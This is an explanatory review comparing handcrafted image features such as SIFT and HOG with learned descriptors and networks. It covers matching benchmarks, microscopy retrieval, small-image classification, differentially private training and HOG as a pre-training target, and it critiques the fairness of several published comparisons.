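SIFT rotates each patch to align with the dominant gradient direction around the keypoint and resizes it according to the keypoint's scale. *From handcrafted to deep local features* (2019) describes this as the usual approach for local features. A learned descriptor computed from the same patches gets the same tolerance of rotation and zoom.

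To match a keypoint, the program looks for the most similar descriptor in the other photograph. Lowe accepted a match only if its distance was less than 0.8 times the distance to the second-best candidate. Distances of 0.30 and 0.60 pass this ratio test, but 0.30 and 0.32 fail, which might happen if the keypoint is on one of many identical windows on a building. Many programs also require the two descriptors to be each other's nearest neighbours.

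Some wrong matches remain, so the program uses a method called RANSAC to check whether the matches fit a single camera movement. RANSAC picks a few matches at random, calculates the camera geometry they imply, counts how many other matches fit it, and repeats. If it picks seven matches at a time, about one try in 128 contains no errors when half of all matches are correct, but only one in ten million when a tenth are correct. A descriptor that produces fewer but more reliable matches can therefore be more useful.

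### Learned descriptors overtake plain SIFT

Fischer, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2014), in *Descriptor Matching with Convolutional Neural Networks*, expected networks to match points badly, because a network trained to recognise categories might ignore the small details that distinguish one point from another. They tested a network with AlexNet's design, trained on ImageNet, and a smaller one trained without category labels to recognise 16,000 image patches after random changes such as rotation, blur and altered contrast.

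In one study, researchers applied six kinds of change to 16 photographs, then used SIFT and two convolutional networks to match each altered version to its original. Both networks beat SIFT overall, by about as much as SIFT beat raw pixel values. On blurred images, the network trained on ImageNet did worse than SIFT, while the other, which had seen blur in training, did slightly better. SIFT was faster on an ordinary processor, taking 3 milliseconds per patch compared with 11 and 38 for the networks.

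The comparison favoured the networks in one respect, because their descriptors came from layers with at least 384 channels, while a SIFT descriptor has 128 numbers. The researchers also chose patch sizes and network layers using the photographs they reported results on, although a smaller standard benchmark gave a similar ranking.

In *Comparative Evaluation of Hand-Crafted and Learned Local Features* (2017), Schönberger, Hardmeier and colleagues asked whether better matching leads to better three-dimensional models. They gave nearly all the descriptors the same SIFT keypoints. Learned descriptors often beat the SIFT baseline, but improved versions of SIFT performed as well as or better than the learned ones, especially in reconstruction.

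Here and in later work, "improved SIFT" refers largely to two changes, RootSIFT and DSP-SIFT. RootSIFT, which Schönberger and colleagues used even for their baseline, divides the descriptor by its sum and takes the square root of each number. Values of 0.64 and 0.04 become 0.8 and 0.2, so the larger is 4 times the smaller instead of 16. Like SIFT's clipping, this reduces the influence of a few strong gradients. DSP-SIFT computes the histograms for several patch sizes around the keypoint and averages them. Averaging reduces the effect of errors in the detector's estimate of scale, which is never exact.

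Many learned descriptors also depend on designed features for their training data. If SIFT matches a point in photograph A to one in B, and the point in B to one in C, a reconstruction program can infer that A and C show the same point, even if SIFT could not match them directly. A network can then learn from the pair A and C. Schönberger and colleagues describe this as a way to train descriptors that go beyond the SIFT matches used to produce their training data.

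In *Image Matching Across Wide Baselines*, Jin, Mishkin and colleagues (2020) built a larger test from nearly 30,000 tourist photographs of 25 landmarks. They reconstructed each landmark from all its photographs, then tested how well each method recovered the camera positions from two photographs, or from up to 25. In published results on an older benchmark that only compares patches, learned descriptors had outperformed SIFT by as much as 39 times. Jin and colleagues found that the gap narrowed dramatically once they tuned the older methods properly, and that classical methods could still beat some supposedly better ones.

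In one example, SIFT with a carefully tuned version of RANSAC beats D2-Net, a learned feature, with RANSAC at default settings. The pipelines differ in both the feature and the RANSAC setup, so the example shows how much tuning matters but doesn't show that SIFT's descriptor is better than D2-Net's.

### PySIFT's case for keeping SIFT

Sivakumar, Rahman and Matta (2026) make the most forceful recent defence of SIFT in *PySIFT*. Their program runs SIFT entirely on a graphics processor and includes RootSIFT and multi-scale pooling. It also lets them replace one stage at a time with a network, using OriNet for the patch's orientation, HardNet for the descriptor, or LightGlue for matching.

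HPatches contains flat scenes, and its score is the share of matches that fall within 10 pixels of the correct point. The other two scores measure how accurately the program recovers camera positions, over error limits of up to 10 degrees.

| System | HPatches | Phototourism | MegaDepth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV's standard SIFT | 0.897 | 0.506 | 0.232 |
| PySIFT | 0.919 | 0.517 | 0.288 |
| PySIFT with OriNet | 0.897 | 0.464 | 0.253 |
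| PySIFT with HardNet | 0.892 | 0.387 | 0.189 |
| PySIFT with LightGlue | 0.921 | 0.517 | 0.286 |
| SuperPoint, a learned detector and descriptor | 0.975 | 0.485 | 0.216 |

PySIFT beats the versions with OriNet and HardNet on all three scores. Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that designed descriptors should stay and that learned matchers can add to them. Their results give little support to the claim about matchers, since LightGlue changes no score by more than 0.002. They acknowledge elsewhere that it adds no measurable benefit.

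The LightGlue version may have actually used the ratio test on the Phototourism photographs. It processed 11 pairs per second, or about 90 milliseconds per pair, yet the paper gives LightGlue's matching time as 186 milliseconds per pair. Sivakumar and colleagues say that LightGlue stops early on easy pairs, which could explain the difference. But the two versions had almost identical speeds and scores, which would also be expected if both had used the ratio test.

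SuperPoint with LightGlue has the highest score in the table on HPatches. On the two harder datasets, Phototourism and MegaDepth, SuperPoint used the ratio test instead, for what the researchers call a fair comparison, so the results don't show how it would do with LightGlue on them.

The ratio test may also explain some of HardNet's poor performance. The typical gap between the best and second-best matches depends on the descriptor, and Schönberger and colleagues found in early experiments that the test suited only SIFT among their descriptors, so they dropped it for all of them. HardNet was also tested without the multi-scale pooling that PySIFT's own descriptor had. Pooling can't be the whole explanation, since OpenCV's SIFT doesn't use it either and still beats HardNet. A fair test would tune the matching rule for each descriptor and pool HardNet's output over the same patch sizes as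 PySIFT's descriptor.

The learned systems in the comparison are also old. HardNet dates from 2017, SuperPoint from 2018 and LightGlue from 2023. *Mismatched* (2024), an evaluation of image matching, cites newer ones, including XFeat, a lightweight feature extractor, and MASt3R, which relates matching to the scene's three-dimensional shape. PySIFT's experiments include neither, so they are better evidence that SIFT remains a strong component than that it beats current learned matching.

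SIFT has practical advantages regardless of these scores. It needs no training, and its detector handles a wide range of image sizes. PySIFT also produced identical output in 100 consecutive runs on the same machine, which is useful in medical work and other areas that need exactly reproducible results. But SuperPoint takes about 15 milliseconds on a small image, around an eighth of PySIFT's detection time.

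### Searching microscope images

Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that networks trained on ordinary photographs may work poorly on unfamiliar material such as microscope images. Vyncke, Nadisic and colleagues (2026) found a way around this problem in *Patch-based Querying Identifies Structures of Interest in Electron Microscopy*. A biologist marks a structure in a few slices of a cell, and the program ranks patches from the other slices by similarity.

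The descriptor comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses a patch into 32 numbers and reconstructs the patch from them. The researchers first trained it on ordinary photographs, then on patches from the cell images, without labels. This second stage raised the retrieval score by a median of 3.65 percentage points.

The adapted autoencoder beat SIFT, HOG and local binary patterns in all seven combinations of structure and dataset. For vesicles, which are small sacs inside cells, it scored 0.79, compared with 0.71 for SIFT, the best designed descriptor. Unlike the autoencoder, SIFT uses a fixed formula that could not be adapted to the images.

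This comparison is less fair than the descriptors' equal length suggests. Vyncke and colleagues shortened the designed descriptors to 32 numbers by averaging consecutive blocks of values. If a block covers four of a SIFT cell's eight orientations, averaging leaves only two numbers for the cell, and edges 45 degrees apart can become indistinguishable. The autoencoder, by contrast, learned which information to keep. Principal component analysis, which the Hungarian team in the plant contest used to shorten SIFT, would have made a similar selection possible for the designed descriptors.

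### Classifying small images

Designed features do much worse than learned ones at classifying varied photographs. *Feature Engineering is Not Dead* (Sen, Maiti and colleagues, 2025) combines HOG, local binary patterns, correlations between neighbouring rows and columns, and permutation entropy, which measures how varied the ordering of nearby values is. The sequences 4, 7, 9 and 7, 9, 10 have the same ordering, while 9, 10, 6 has a different one. A smooth ramp repeats one ordering, so it has low entropy, while noise contains many orderings and has high entropy.

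On CIFAR-10, an SVM using 1,281 of these features per image was right 64.8% of the time.

| Features on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Designed features with an SVM | 64.8% |
| One layer of filters learned by clustering, from Coates and colleagues | 79.6% |
| MobileNetV2, pretrained on ImageNet | 92.4% |
| MobileNetV2 and the designed features together, with an SVM | 93.1% |

The filters from Coates and colleagues are the most informative comparison because they needed neither labels nor a deep network. Clustering patches of the training images gained 15 points, although the description was about three times as long. MobileNetV2, a small network from 2018, is far from the limit of learned features. The Vision Transformer, pretrained on about 300 million images, reached 99.5% in 2020.

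HOG is limited less by its edge filters than by combining their outputs only once, by a fixed rule. Linse and colleagues' fixed-filter network did about as well as MobileNetV2 because it learned how to combine its filters' outputs over many layers.

Sen and colleagues take the 0.7-point gain in the last row as evidence that designed features add something MobileNetV2 lacks. But they also replaced the network's classifier with an SVM and did not report how an SVM performs on the network's features alone. The SVM could account for some or all of the gain.

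Designed features come closer to the accuracy of convolutional networks when objects always appear in the same position. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, Sen and colleagues' system reached 91.2%, compared with the 93% to 94% they quote for convolutional networks. Each HOG cell covers roughly the same part of a shirt or shoe in every image, so the classifier doesn't have to allow for much variation in position.

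The same effect appears in facial expression recognition. Galkaduwa (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Handcrafted Feature Learning and Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared an SVM using HOG features with a small convolutional network. The SVM scored 98.4% and the network 96.9% on CK+, a set of aligned faces with exaggerated expressions. The network did better on KDEF, whose expressions are more natural (72.4% to 58.2%), and on faces collected from the internet (51.6% to 44.0%).

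HOG's lead on CK+ is about three pictures in a test set of roughly 200. Galkaduwa kept each person's KDEF pictures together in either the training or the test set, but doesn't report doing so for CK+. Both methods may therefore have been tested on CK+ pictures of people who were also in the training set.

### Training with private images

A trained network can reveal details of its training images, which is a problem if they are medical scans. Differential privacy limits this risk by guaranteeing that adding or removing one image changes the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance for failure. This factor is about 2.7 for ε = 1 and 3,000 for ε = 8, so a smaller ε gives much stronger protection.

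The usual method for differentially private training clips each image's gradient to a maximum length, sums the gradients in a batch, and adds random noise before updating the weights. Each step uses up some of the privacy budget, so a network that learns its features from scratch must do so in a limited number of noisy steps.

*Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2021) uses the scattering transform, whose wavelet filters are fixed. Computing an image's features therefore uses no information from other people's images, and only the classifier on top needs private training. A small convolutional network trained on these features reached 69.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 3. The best earlier network trained end to end had reached about 66%, with a much weaker privacy guarantee.

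Tramèr and Boneh found that models using scattering features learned faster than end-to-end networks even without any noise, which suggests that their advantage is needing fewer steps. A classifier on fixed features also has fewer weights, and so receives less noise in total, but this does not seem to explain the advantage, because making the end-to-end networks smaller did not help. End-to-end training overtook scattering features only with roughly ten times as much private data. Features learned from public photographs did better than either.

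Later work reduced the advantage of designed features. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, trained a 40-layer network end to end and reached 81.4% on CIFAR-10, though at ε = 8. Tang, Panda and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes*, then raised the best result at ε = 1 from 60.6% to 72.3%. They first trained a network on artificial images produced by random processes, which contain nobody's data. Like the scattering transform, this gave them useful features without weakening the privacy guarantee, but the features were learned.

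### HOG as a training target

A designed feature can also help train a network without being part of it. In *Masked Feature Prediction for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training* (2021), Wei, Fan and colleagues introduced MaskFeat, which hides parts of an image or video and trains a vision transformer to predict the HOG features of the hidden parts. They then trained the network on labelled images as usual, and the final network takes pixels as input without computing HOG.

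"Masked Feature Prediction for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training" compared five kinds of target for a network to predict in the hidden parts of an image. For a medium-sized transformer, predicting HOG led to 83.6% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 82.5% for predicting pixel colours. Features from DINO, a network trained without labels, did slightly better than HOG, but using them requires training DINO first, while HOG takes almost no computation.

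Wei and colleagues found that HOG's local contrast normalisation was essential to this result. Suppose the hidden part contains an edge where pixel values change from 20 to 100, and the network predicts an edge with the correct shape and position but with values of 10 and 50. The squared pixel errors are 100 and 2,500, even though the network had little information about the contrast. After normalisation, the two edges have the same HOG features, so the error is zero. Training can then focus on the position and direction of edges.

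Pixel targets benefit from a similar change. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict missing pixels and got better features when they normalised the target pixels within each patch.
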